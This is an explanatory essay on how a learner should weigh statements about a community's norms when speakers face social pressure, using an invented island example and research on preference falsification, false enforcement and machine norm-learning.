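# Weighing What Different Speakers Say When Learning a Community's Norms

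## What can be learned from people saying what is allowed

Normative testimony is a particular speaker's statement, in a particular situation, that a behaviour is required, forbidden or optional. Examples are "You can't park there" and a colleague's remark that nobody here wears a tie. Newcomers to a school, a workplace or a foreign town learn much of what is allowed there from such remarks. The remarks are not equally good evidence, because speakers differ in power and in how freely they can talk. A trainee explaining the dress code while a manager listens, for example, may speak less freely than the manager would. To learn what the workplace really accepts, a newcomer has to decide how much weight to give each explanation. Philosophers of testimony, researchers on social norms and computer scientists who want machines to learn local customs have each worked on parts of this problem.

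### Two remarks about shoes

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in computer science, uses an invented example. A traveller visits a friend, Mary (named Karli in the dissertation but Mary in an earlier version), who has moved to a remote island where a people called the Flarps live. In the island's library, Mary whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public, but the traveller keeps them on. Later, in a coffee shop, the traveller watches a boss scold the barista, Demarcus, who then yells at a customer, "put on your shoes!" The traveller hears more remarks about shoes that day, many of them agreeing with Mary. By evening the traveller is fairly sure that the Flarps do not require shoes, but cannot tell whether they prohibit shoes or leave the choice to each person. Demarcus contradicted Mary, but the traveller gives his remark less weight because he was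 under some pressure.

The visitor hears testimony and uses it, at least to begin with, to learn normative beliefs, which are what people privately hold to be required, forbidden or optional. Olson writes the two in almost the same form. A normative belief has a holder (or a set of holders), a behaviour, the circumstances in which the norm applies, and a verdict on the behaviour. A piece of normative testimony has a speaker instead of a holder, and also includes the situation in which the speaker spoke. For Demarcus, that situation is roughly "in the coffee shop, after a scolding from his boss". Without this entry, a learner could not treat the same words differently when they come from a man at ease and from a man in trouble. To learn a community's norm, the learner takes many such records from its members and returns one belief for the whole set.

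Each record includes two circumstances, where the norm applies and where the speaker is, and the shoe story shows how easily they can be confused. Mary sits in a library and talks about public places in general. Demarcus stands in a coffee shop and shouts at a customer, and Olson records his words as a claim about shoes in public. But Demarcus may have meant only the shop, in which case he and Mary don't disagree. In many seaside towns, people can go barefoot on the pavement but not in a café. He also gave an order rather than reporting what anyone believes. Getting from "put on your shoes!" to "Demarcus holds that shoes are obligatory in public" therefore takes some interpretation, even before considering whether he is honest.

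The verdicts come from deontic logic, the logic of duty, which sorts every behaviour into exactly one of three statuses. People must perform an obligatory act, must not perform an impermissible one, and may choose whether to perform an optional one. Ordinary talk often doesn't identify a single status. "You may wear shoes" rules out only impermissible, so wearing shoes could be optional or obligatory. "They're strict about shoes here" rules out only optional. Mary's "you don't have to" rules out only obligatory, which makes the behaviour *omissible*, meaning either optional or impermissible. Olson represents her remark as support for the pair {optional, impermissible} and does not divide that support between the two.

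In conversation, most people would take Mary to mean that shoes are optional, since a friend who knew of a ban would presumably mention it. The formal reading ignores this inference, which is perhaps too cautious. The ambiguity matters more to visitors who keep their shoes on, because they may be breaking a rule, than to those who take them off. If shoes are omissible, bare feet are acceptable either way.

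### Five things the visitor might want to know

"The Flarps think shoes are omissible" can mean several things, because a community norm is the standard that someone attributes to a group, and people attribute standards on different grounds. The visitor might want to know how many Flarps hold a given belief about shoes, what Flarps expect of one another, which rule the people in charge treat as in force, what will happen to a stranger with bare feet, or what is morally right. Each of these is a possible target, the exact question about the community that the testimony is supposed to answer. The value of Mary and Demarcus as witnesses depends on the target.

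To estimate what share of members hold a belief, a learner can treat Mary and Demarcus as two respondents in a poll. Olson describes how a strict frequentist, someone who treats probabilities as long-run proportions, would make the estimate. Given a hundred statements, half calling shoes wrong and half calling them fine, the frequentist would report that half the Flarps believe each. Olson objects that people can say what they do not believe, so the statements may not show how many people hold each belief. That is true, but even two candid respondents would reveal almost nothing about the proportions on a whole island.

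Olson's formalism returns one belief for the group rather than the share of members who hold it, so it does not show how divided the island is. It assumes that a belief of an agent is also a belief of their group. Taken literally, this premise implies that the Flarps believe shoes are both obligatory and omissible if Mary and Demarcus are both sincere. It also attributes the resulting belief to Flarps whom the visitor has never met, which Olson lists among the limitations as a potential for prejudice.

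What members expect of one another can also differ from what they privately think. Graham, in *Social Knowledge and Social Norms*, describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of these expectations, in which a shared habit is not enough for a social norm. Wearing a coat in winter is only a custom, because everyone does it to keep warm. Driving on one side of the road is a convention, because drivers do it to avoid one another. A social norm requires people to believe that others think they ought to behave in a certain way, and to prefer behaving that way on condition that others do think so. Informal rewards and punishments maintain this preference, and Bicchieri holds that such pressure often influences people more than their personal values do.

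A hypothetical island of 100 adults shows how far private beliefs can differ from perceived expectations. Suppose 80 of them privately consider shoes optional, but 70 believe the others think everyone should wear them, and those 70 would rather meet that expectation than defy it. Most people would say in a private survey that shoes are optional, yet most would wear them. Demarcus is a better witness here than he first appears, because shouting to satisfy his boss shows what he thinks his boss expects, whether or not he agrees. However, this is evidence about only one person's expectations, not the whole population's. Mary's remark also helps, provided she is reporting what she has noticed about other people and not only her own opinion.

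Rules that officials recognise as in force are closer to what a lawyer would mean by a norm, and they can bind a place where hardly anyone likes them. If the coffee shop has a rule about footwear, an employee who has just been reprimanded probably knows it, whatever he privately thinks of it. Graham describes a schoolteacher, a devout creationist, who must teach evolution and studies it until she is close to expert. On a field trip she finds a fossil which shows that ancient humans lived nearby, and she tells her pupils so without believing it. Graham argues that the children still come to know it, since she would not have said it unless the science supported it. Philosophers dispute the example, and some deny that knowledge can pass from a speaker who lacks it. But the example makes it plausible that an insincere speaker can be a reliable guide to something other than her own mind, and Demarcus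 may be a reliable guide to the shop's rule in the same way.

This reasoning is weak in one respect, because Olson never mentions what the scolding was about. The visitor infers from what Demarcus did next that it was about shoes. If the boss was angry about a dropped tray and Demarcus took it out on the nearest customer, both the scolding and the outburst are poor evidence about the rule. A separate question is how far a boss's position entitles him to set rules outside his own premises. Mary's whisper is weak evidence about whether there is an official rule, because people say "you don't have to" about all sorts of rules that nobody enforces.

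A visitor hardly needs testimony to learn what sanctions a newcomer will meet. Demarcus shouted at a customer without shoes, and the shouting was a sanction whatever he was thinking at the time. According to Olson, an observer can easily check outward conditions, such as whether a demand comes from an authority or whether breaking it has bad consequences, but cannot check inner ones, such as what people believe, in the same way. That seems right about consequences but less clearly right about authority, since which rule officials recognise depends partly on what they accept, and officials can misrepresent that like anyone else.

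Olson also suggests that a visitor who has learned the Flarps' beliefs can predict that a given Flarp will not complain about bare feet. This prediction holds only to the extent that people's complaints match their beliefs, and Olson thinks Demarcus may not have believed his own complaint. A traveller who only wants a quiet holiday should therefore take Demarcus more seriously than Mary inside the coffee shop, even if the traveller is sure that he did not mean it.

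Neither remark shows what is morally right, which is the remaining target. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) defines morality as objective norms, which may condemn what a society accepts and may exist in no one's mind or behaviour. Olson openly assumes that there are such norms, though not everyone agrees. But people do seem to treat moral questions as a separate kind. Olson cites work by Elliot Turiel and others in which people's judgements of moral transgressions depended less on authority, and applied more generally, than their judgements of breaches of convention. For example, a boss can decide whether customers wear shoes in the shop, but few people think he can decide whether it is all right to hit them.

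### Describing a norm and adopting it

The first four targets belong to descriptive ethics, the study of what a population believes to be right and wrong or enforces as such. Moral rightness belongs to prescriptive ethics, which asks what people should do. A visitor can confidently conclude that the Flarps hold shoes to be omissible, and even go barefoot out of courtesy, without having a view on whether anyone should wear them. Olson uses the term *norm adoption* only for a further step, in which someone takes a norm that others have given evidence for and makes it their own normative attitude, and argues that this step needs its own reasons. If the Flarps believed that murder was acceptable, a good description of them would include that belief, and a learner who adopted their norms without further reasons would come to accept murder.

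The same utterance can thus be good evidence for one purpose and none for another. Olson illustrates this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after it had picked up misogyny and racism from users. A troll's hateful claim is usable evidence of what a population thinks people should do, but Olson says the learner ought to disregard it when working out what it should think. He therefore wants machines to start with moral first principles and check what they hear against them. He himself raises the objection that a machine would hold those principles only because its programmers supplied them, which looks like further testimony from more favoured speakers. He answers that sufficiently abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but admits that the objection is serious.

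Learners who adopt whatever they hear have a problem even if the people around them are decent. Olson illustrates this with Gullible Joe, a character borrowed from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and he believes them. If the moon turned out to be made of cheese, Joe's belief would be true, but it wouldn't be knowledge, because he would have believed his friends even if the moon were rock. Someone who adopts their community's morals without checking them is in the same position, and may be right only because they happened to land among decent people.

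This difficulty does not arise for conventions. Olson notes that his belief that he should wear a business suit to a meeting can rest only on evidence from other people. A convention has no further standard behind it that the community could get wrong, so a learner who follows the community is not right by luck. Some conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, gain moral force because people rely on them. The island's footwear norm looks like a convention, which is partly why the example is so clear. The visitor can learn the norm from other people because they are its only source.

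Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should take moral beliefs on another person's word, and their debate can seem to undermine the visitor's whole method. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys the debate. Hills's puzzle concerns *pure* moral testimony, a moral claim made without supporting reasons, such as a bare "it is wrong to eat animals". A standard example comes from her earlier article, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor accepts this and doesn't consider the question further. Many readers feel that something is wrong here, although Eleanor may well have acquired knowledge.

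Hills explains the unease in terms of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words and reach the right verdict about a similar case, and people can't acquire these skills just by taking someone's word. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told her it was right does the right thing, but her action lacks moral worth.

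Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and are sensible to do so. They may suspect their own judgement is biased, or know a friend who is quicker to notice unfairness. She argues that cases like Eleanor's disturb readers because of the ignorance or controversy in them, not the reliance on testimony. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Hills grants that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

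Whoever is right, the visitor is asking a different kind of question. What Flarps believe about shoes is a non-moral fact, and Hills observes that nobody disputes trusting a friend on non-moral matters. One of Sliwa's examples shows the difference. A couple planning a wedding consult a friend about whether it would be fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents for a larger contribution. They rely on the friend's moral judgement if they want to know whether it *is* fair, but only on her grasp of psychology if they want to know whether his parents would *think* it fair. The visitor is asking the second kind of question about everyone on an island.

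The visitor also loses nothing by failing to understand the Flarps' reasons. An anthropologist can report correctly that a people forbids some food without knowing why. Hills also discusses the worry that reliable moral experts are hard to find, but it doesn't apply here, since Mary can know what she thinks about shoes however bad her moral judgement is. Even deferring to the islanders on how to behave would be fairly safe where shoes are concerned. Matheson (2017), who does find something to explain in moral deference, remarks in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* that deferring to others looks perfectly appropriate in etiquette. The doubts about moral deference apply only when a learner treats a report of what Flarps believe as a reason to think that the Flarps are right.

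### Why begin by counting everyone equally

A visitor who knows only that the speakers belong to the community has no reason to prefer one over another, so the remaining option is to count their statements equally. Work on testimony in general gives this some support. Graham defends the view that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them. Tyler Burge calls this the Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept what others present as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Thomas Reid held a similar view in the eighteenth century, arguing that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. This default applies to every speaker, so the barista and the friend start with the same credit.

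Philosophers called reductionists reject the principle. They require independent evidence that a speaker is sincere and competent before they believe what the speaker says, so they would trust both islanders less than Graham would. But without such evidence about either islander, they too would have no reason to trust one more than the other. Both views therefore support treating the islanders equally at the start.

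How much weight each speaker should get depends on what we want to learn. If we want to know what share of Flarps hold a belief, counting every member equally is close to a definition of the task. If we want to know which rule the shop enforces, one sentence from the boss may be better evidence than twenty from customers. Equal counting also requires deciding what to count. If Mary mentions shoes at breakfast, lunch and dinner, counting every statement equally gives her three times the influence of someone who spoke once. Olson notes that one person could dominate the evidence this way, and suggests that it might be fairer to use only each speaker's most recent statement.

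The Acceptance Principle includes an exception, and Graham stresses that default trust is compatible with vigilance. Demarcus's situation should make a hearer vigilant. Another of Graham's cases, adapted from Robert Nozick, shows why. A father visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. What he says is true and sincere, but she cannot rely on it to learn how the boy is, because he would have said the same had the boy been ill, so as not to upset her. With his boss a few feet away, Demarcus might have told the customer to put shoes on regardless of his own view. Olson makes the same point with a remorseless meat-eater who, only because there are vegans at the table, says that eating animals is wrong. He adds that Demarcus's words would carry much more weight if his boss were not around.

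Mary seems a better source than the barista. Olson assumes that people talk openly in the Flarp library and therefore rates her remark as far more reliable. But Mary moved to the island from elsewhere and may have misread her neighbours. Olson counts her as a Flarp, so her own opinion is one of the community's opinions, but if she meant to report what Flarps in general accept, she could be honest and still be wrong. She may also have wanted to put a guest at ease. She may have whispered only because she was in a library, or because she did not want to be overheard.

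Demarcus may not have meant what he said, while the doubt about Mary is more about how much she knows. A visitor who gives their statements equal weight ignores both doubts. But ignoring Demarcus entirely would also be a mistake, because a scolding doesn't show that he disagrees with his boss. He may have thought for years that customers ought to wear shoes.

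## What pressure does to statements about norms

The traveller gave Demarcus's words less weight because his boss had just scolded him. This was sensible only if pressure makes people say something different from what they think, and if a listener can tell roughly when it has. Sociologists, economists and psychologists have run experiments on both points. Few of these experiments are directly about norms, so much of the evidence applies to a newcomer only by analogy, though the analogy is sometimes close.

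People's statements about norms can differ from their beliefs even without pressure. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a computer science paper, gives the example of Karli, who says "do not share my medical records". A listener who concludes that she would object to her mother seeing her prescriptions is estimating what she believes, because Karli may be happy with that exception and not have mentioned it. Such differences could go in any direction. A speaker under pressure, who expects punishment or reward for what they say about a norm, will tend to shift their statements away from their beliefs and towards the view preferred by whoever can punish or reward them.

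### Saying what one does not think

The economist Timur Kuran calls this misstatement of one's views *preference falsification*. On his account, people choose a public position by weighing what they stand to gain or lose from it. Speaking one's mind brings some satisfaction, but other people's approval or anger may outweigh it. A villager who sees nothing wrong with marriage between castes may therefore condemn it in front of neighbours who expect him to. The neighbours then hear one more condemnation, which makes it harder for the next doubter to be honest. In this way a society can keep a rule that most of its members privately dislike.

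In the extreme case, a listener learns nothing from what people say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyses an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but fears looking biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information.

Pressure also affects who speaks. *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige* (Hauk, 2022) models a society in which people with unorthodox views are less likely to express them when their peers keep quiet and when the elite is prestigious. A newcomer there might hear nothing false and still overestimate how far people agree. Giving less weight to what pressured speakers say would not fix this, because the missing opinions belong to people who said nothing.

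### Enforcing a rule one privately rejects

Demarcus stated a view and also demanded that somebody else comply. Listeners may find a demand more convincing than a remark, because it is hard to see why anyone would impose a rule they dislike. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) suggests why someone might. People who go along with a norm only for approval worry that others will see through them, and criticising someone who breaks it can make them look like true believers. The paper uses *false enforcement* to mean publicly enforcing a norm that one does not privately endorse.

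In their first experiment, 52 students tasted what they believed were three different nonalcoholic wines. All three samples came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to the third. Before rating the wines, each student saw ratings from four other tasters, who were in fact computer simulations. The four praised the first wine and gave poor marks to the second, which was identical to the first. A fifth simulated taster, who rated after the student, gave these two wines the same mark. Everyone then graded the others' skill as tasters. Half of the students did so anonymously, and half believed that the group would see their grades.

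One student's data were lost, and 27 of the remaining 51 rated the second wine below the first. These conformists favoured the four tasters who had agreed with them over the dissenter when their grades were public, but favoured the dissenter when their grades were private. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter either way. The students rated the wines before they knew whether their grades would be public, so the number who conformed should not have differed between the two conditions. But the groups were small, with thirteen or fourteen conformists in each condition if they split evenly.

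The second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, presented as the work of a Harvard philosopher. Students who judged the passage anonymously gave it an average grade of 1.56, where an A is 4. Those who judged it publicly, after reading four favourable verdicts, gave it 2.73. Students who had praised the passage again favoured its admirers over a lone critic only when the group could see their grades. In private they rated the critic and the admirers about equally, a slightly weaker result than in the wine study, where conformists had sided with the dissenter.

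The students in these experiments imposed real, if mild, sanctions, but they were hardly enforcing a norm. As Willer and his colleagues acknowledge, whether a wine is good is not a question about what anyone should do. In their pilot study, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine, but the 18 students ignored them and rated the clean wine higher. This suggests that mild pressure from strangers works only on people who have some doubt about their own judgement. Someone with a settled opinion about shoes might resist it.

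Demarcus faced stronger pressure than the students in the experiments, who had only the opinion of strangers to worry about. Nobody there had power over them or had told them to enforce anything. Demarcus may have shouted at the customer to convince his boss that he believed in the rule, which would be false enforcement if he privately disliked it. But if keeping barefoot customers out is part of a barista's job, he may have shouted simply to do his job, without pretending to believe in the rule.

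### How much a public statement still reveals

The economist Luca Braghieri tested statements much closer to normative testimony in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), which compared what students say about sensitive topics in private and in public. He asked 1,699 students at two University of California campuses to rate their agreement with a series of claims from 0 to 10. Several claims concerned what an institution should require or allow. One was that the university should allow students to wear blackface for Halloween.

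Braghieri randomly assigned the students to a private condition that promised anonymity or to a public one. In the last of three rounds, students in the public condition read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and saw their own names on the screen. Their answers shifted towards the views that students considered more acceptable on campus. For the eight sensitive claims used in all three rounds, Braghieri reports shifts of 0.11 to 0.33 points, most of them individually too small to distinguish from chance. Answers on less charged topics, such as whether to abolish the one-cent coin, hardly changed overall.

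Shifts of this size sound harmless. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, even a large shift would be harmless, because a listener could subtract it. People who read letters of recommendation do something similar when they treat faint praise as criticism. The difficulty is that speakers differ in how much they care what others think. In Braghieri's model, a speaker whose private position is π chooses the statement x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

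ς · s · r · E(π | x) − c(x, π)

E(π | x) is the position the audience will attribute to the speaker after hearing x, on a scale where higher positions earn more esteem. ς is the speaker's concern for their image, s is the sensitivity of the topic, and r is the share of the audience that will learn what the speaker said. The last term, c(x, π), is the discomfort of misstating one's view, which grows with the size of the misstatement.

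When s and r are small enough, everyone tells the truth. When they are larger, a public 7 may come from a candid person whose view is a 7 or from an anxious one whose view is a 5. Listeners cannot tell the two apart, however well they understand the pressure. Braghieri calls this *scrambling*. Information can also disappear through *pooling*, where people with different views all give the same safe answer.

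Braghieri could not observe students' private opinions, so he checked how well their answers predicted things he could observe. Before the survey, students had decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to Athlete Ally, an organisation that supports the inclusion of transgender women in women's sports. He used their answers about transgender athletes to separate donors from non-donors, and scored the result on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Private answers scored 0.83 and public ones 0.73. When he used answers to all the sensitive questions to identify Democrats, the scores were 0.82 and 0.75 respectively.

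Braghieri also calculated *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a working paper on the first round, he found that students' public statements carried 25 to 50 per cent less information about their characteristics and choices than their private ones did. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent for the published study.

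A small average shift can therefore come with a large loss of information. Someone who knew the average shift could correct for it and estimate the students' average opinion fairly well, but would still misjudge individual speakers. Pressure matters less for a visitor who wants to know the island's average opinion than for one who wants to know what Demarcus believes.

The average can still hide disagreement. Independents and Republicans adjusted their answers more than Democrats did. In the first round, the gap between liberal students and the rest was one and a half times as large in private as in public. A newcomer who believed the public statements would overestimate how united the campus was.

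These results apply fairly directly to norms, because the students were saying what their university ought to require or permit. However, they were not reporting which rules were in force, and the only penalty they faced was other students' disapproval.

### When members misjudge one another

Saudi Arabia provides a real example of the situation on the imaginary island, where most people privately thought shoes were optional but believed their neighbours disagreed. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked young married men there about women working outside the home. By custom, a husband usually had the final word on whether his wife took a job. The vast majority of the men privately supported women working, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them. They made the same mistake about their own neighbours.

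Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people privately reject a view but each thinks the others hold it. To test whether the mistake mattered, the researchers told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even at some cost to themselves. Four months later, the men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home, according to an earlier version of the paper that Bursztyn and colleagues circulated in 2018.

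*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how a woman's job affects her family. People can underestimate support for a general permission without misjudging every related opinion.

The Saudi study comes closest of these to the traveller's problem because it is about what people think should be allowed. But it does not show that anyone lied. The men may have got the wrong impression from neighbours who misstated their views, neighbours who never discussed the subject, or an older generation's habits. The private answers could also be slightly too favourable if some men wanted to please the researchers, although the change in their behaviour suggests that mistaken beliefs about one another had been holding them back.

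The findings create a problem for anyone who relies on informants. A Saudi man who said that most of his neighbours opposed women working could have been sincere, under no pressure himself, and wrong. If pressure had kept his neighbours quiet, it would have misled the listener even though the man was honest. Mary could mislead the traveller in the same way if the Flarps rarely speak openly about shoes.

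### How listeners respond to constrained speech

Even a listener who knows about the pressure may not allow for it properly. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked university students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Readers who were told that an instructor had assigned the writer's side still tended to think that the writer held the view in the essay. Jones and Harris considered this a mistake, because they thought an essay reveals its writer's attitude only if the writer was free to choose a side. Many later experiments have found the same tendency, which psychologists call the *correspondence bias*.

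Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, reply that it is rational to infer something about a writer's views from an assigned essay. This would be a mistake only if the writer had no choice, as with a gun to the head. Ordinary instructions leave some choice. When the psychologist Steven Sherman told students in 1980 to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70 per cent complied.

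Suppose that half of a class of 100 favours the policy, and that all 50 supporters and 20 of the 50 opponents write the essay. Supporters then wrote 50 of the 70 essays. A reader who initially puts the chance that a student supports the policy at 50 per cent should therefore raise it to about 71 per cent after seeing that student's essay, even knowing that the instructor assigned the side.

Essays also differ in conviction, since a writer who shares the assigned view may argue it wholeheartedly, while one who doesn't may waffle. Walker and colleagues therefore treat the situation and the person's disposition as matters of degree that add together to make an action more or less likely. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while a guard watches. If 73 per cent of visitors would give unwatched and 92 per cent give when watched, the guard makes giving more likely,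 but a watched donation is still some evidence of generosity.

Michael Morris and Richard Larrick tested this explanation in 1995 by repeating the Castro experiment and also asking readers how likely people on each side were to write the essay if an instructor told them to. The readers' conclusions were consistent with their answers. This supports their reasoning, but not their starting assumptions. A reader who overestimates how easily students can refuse an assignment will reason correctly but reach the wrong conclusion. So will a traveller who has never had a boss and imagines that Demarcus could simply have ignored his.

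The Castro experiments concern attitudes to a politician, and the writer had an instructor rather than an employer. They are still a relevant analogy for Demarcus, because he too may have been following an instruction. They support giving his words some weight, and more if he could easily have said nothing or if he argued for the rule at greater length than his boss required.

Listeners can also take pressured behaviour as a sign of sincerity. In their third experiment, Willer and colleagues described a person who had publicly praised Sokal's unintelligible passage, and asked 45 students to guess that person's earlier, confidential opinion of it. Some students read that the person had also given a critic of the passage a low mark for competence. They guessed a confidential rating of 7.73 out of 10, compared with 6.31 among students who read that the person had marked everyone the same. They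 were also less inclined to suspect the person of pretending. If people use enforcement to hide their doubts, listeners should draw the opposite conclusion.

In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019) question how widely this holds. They point to cases where audiences readily suspect that someone is enforcing a norm to hide their own deviance, and they use experiments to find out when this suspicion arises. The 45 students were also in a laboratory, reading about a stranger. Someone who knew the enforcer, or had just watched his boss shout at him, would have more evidence about his motives.

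Braghieri also tested listeners by asking 656 students to predict how their fellow students had answered his survey. According to Orlando, they tended to take public statements as authentic when nothing drew their attention to social image. When Braghieri asked them to forecast private answers, though, they overestimated how much the public answers differed from the private ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, he had shown students two worked examples of this difference, and their forecasts of the average were fairly accurate.

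Even those students were wrong about who had adjusted their answers. Most didn't realize that political affiliation mattered most, and the most common belief was that men and white students had adjusted more. They also overestimated how well agreement with certain political claims indicated a speaker's ideology.

Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) found a similar pattern in *Inference from Biased Polls*. Participants predicted other people's choices after seeing either real choices with money at stake or unpaid claims about what people would choose. They were reasonably sceptical of the unpaid claims, but their scepticism did not match the direction or size of the exaggeration, so they doubted some credible claims and believed some unreliable ones.

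People make some allowance for a speaker's surroundings. In an experiment in his dissertation, the economist Fiorin found that participants judged someone less harshly for publicly expressing a political view they disliked if most people around the speaker held it. They made no such allowance for someone who held the view privately. This suggests people understand that the people around a speaker may influence what the speaker says in public. Together, the experiments suggest that listeners can allow for pressure when they notice it, but that they often miss it, and misjudge its strength and whom it affects.

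### Signs of pressure that a listener can see

A listener who wants to do better can start with the audience. Willer and Braghieri both changed people's statements by changing who would see them, so this sign has the best experimental support. The listener also needs to know which view the audience favours, because in Braghieri's model people misstate their views only in the direction that earns esteem. A statement against the audience's preference is therefore more credible. If Demarcus had said in front of his boss that shoes don't matter, the traveller would have had good reason to believe him.

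What an audience favours can change quickly. Fiorin offered people a bonus if they let researchers make a donation to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. People were less likely to accept when they expected the surveyor to see their decision, but this difference disappeared once they came to think Donald Trump was more popular. A newcomer who has learned to distrust one kind of public statement may need to reconsider after an election or a change of manager.

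The experiments hardly tested dependence on a superior, which is easy to observe and seems an obvious source of pressure. Their participants mostly faced strangers or fellow students. Willer and colleagues conjecture that false enforcement is stronger in groups whose approval people rely on, such as religious, military and professional ones. Before discounting what a dependent speaker says, a listener also needs some sign that the superior cares about the norm in question, because the dependence is there whatever the topic. A barista relies on his boss for his wages even when he talks about football, and nobody would discount his opinion of the local team for that reason.

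A recent sanction can be that sign. If the boss scolded Demarcus about shoes and he demanded shoes from a customer a minute later, the two events are probably connected. None of these experiments tested the effect of a recent reprimand, so both its strength and any number assigned to it are matters of judgement. The traveller should not treat how forcefully Demarcus shouted as a sign of conviction, because people who want to look sincere have a reason to be harsh.

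The most revealing sign is a change of message in private. Suppose Demarcus tells the traveller after work that the shoe rule is silly. The contrast suggests that he shouted for his boss's benefit, though he may now be telling a foreign visitor what he thinks the visitor wants to hear. His private opinion would be more convincing if he gave something up to act on it, as Braghieri's donors did when they gave up part of a prize. The experiments compared different people in public and in private, so they do not show how often one person changes their story or why. If Demarcus instead defends the rule after work, with his boss gone and nothing to gain, the traveller has little reason left to discount what he said in the shop.

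## Estimating how reliable a statement is

A watching boss or a recent scolding is a reason to trust Demarcus less than Mary, but it doesn't show how much less. For his example, Olson assumes a reliability of 0.9 for Mary's whisper and 0.3 for Demarcus's shout, where reliability is the chance that a statement conveys the speaker's own normative belief. To estimate real figures, a listener could draw on their own experience or watch what the speaker does. Researchers with more time could survey many speakers, or infer who is well informed from which speakers agree with each other.

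### Projecting one's own honesty

Olson suggests that listeners start by judging a speaker's reliability from their own, an idea he calls the "As Reliable as Me" hypothesis. The listener imagines being in the speaker's situation and estimates how often they would state their true normative belief. Assuming that other people are like them, they use this estimate as the speaker's reliability. A traveller who would be honest nine times in ten in a quiet library assigns Mary a reliability of 0.9. If the same traveller would be honest only three times in ten just after a scolding, they assign Demarcus 0.3.

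This is because people can watch dice land but cannot observe anyone's beliefs except their own. A hearer does know both what they themselves think and what they say. Olson argues that a hearer can therefore estimate the frequency of honesty, but not of the Flarps' opinion of shoes. If Mary is honest, she believes that shoes are omissible; otherwise, her remark gives the hearer no reason to change their view. A reliability of 0.3 for Demarcus thus does not mean a 70 per cent chance that he thinks shoes are unnecessary.

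In Olson's formal statement of the hypothesis, the hearer can consider any behaviour and any verdict, not just those about shoes, provided the situation is the same. This gives one number for the situation, so whatever Demarcus says about norms just after a scolding gets 0.3, whether he repeats his boss's view or contradicts it.

### When hearer and speaker are not alike

The assumption that other people are like the hearer is weakest where they differ in power or in what they stand to lose. Suppose the traveller is a surgeon with savings, who pictures the scolding and expects to speak freely eight times in ten. Demarcus, who has rent to pay and no other job to go to, would manage it three times in ten, so the surgeon's 0.8, though fair for a surgeon, overestimates the barista's honesty. A visitor who once lost a job for answering back might instead underestimate, giving a probability of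 0.1 for a barista whose uncle owns the shop.

Olson could reply that the hearer should include these facts in the situation. His record for Demarcus already mentions the scolding, and it could mention the rent too. The surgeon would then ask how honest they would be if they had Demarcus's wages and prospects. That is a better question, but the surgeon has no experience to draw on in answering it, and the hypothesis was appealing because it let hearers consult their own experience instead of guessing about other minds.

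People can find it hard to predict even those similar to them. Braghieri's forecasters were students judging other students, and they misjudged who had changed their answers in public. However, he did not ask the forecasters how honest they would have been themselves, so this did not directly test Olson's idea.

The hearer's own opinions also affect the estimate. A hearer who agrees with the boss about shoes can be honest in front of him without defying him, but one who finds the rule silly cannot. If both think about shoes when imagining the scene, they will give Demarcus different scores even if they are equally brave. Thinking about many different norms would reduce this problem, but the average would still depend on how often the hearer agrees with bosses.

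A machine has a more basic difficulty, because it has never feared a boss and so has no such experience to project. Olson acknowledges this "cold start" problem. He suggests that designers might give artificial agents needs and desires similar to ours, but leaves the question open. When he tested his theory in software, he set the reliability of every statement to 0.9 by hand. After receiving statements about ordinary norms, the program correctly answered all 109 questions about what the community permitted. This shows that the program could learn from testimony, but it is not evidence for the hypothesis, which the program never used.

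### Trusting a speaker's morals

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes an earlier program that also used 0.9, but for a different reason. The program learned norms from simple English sentences. For each sentence, it assigned 0.9 to the verdict and left 0.1 uncommitted, which Olson and Forbus explain as "a measure of trust that is never complete". In their example, the program learns about eating on a bus from five sources. The driver and a sign say that people can eat there, two friends say that they shouldn't, and a stranger says that they should. The program ends up with about 0.47 each for optional and impermissible, because each verdict has two sources and the program gives the driver no more weight than a friend.

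In later work, the two researchers called these numbers "moral trust" and abandoned that interpretation. They explained that a learner that weighted speakers by moral trust could not learn the norms of an immoral population. For example, if everyone in a town sincerely approved of cheating strangers, a learner with better morals would distrust the residents' judgement and give their statements little weight. It would therefore remain unsure whether they approve of cheating, even though they had all said they did.

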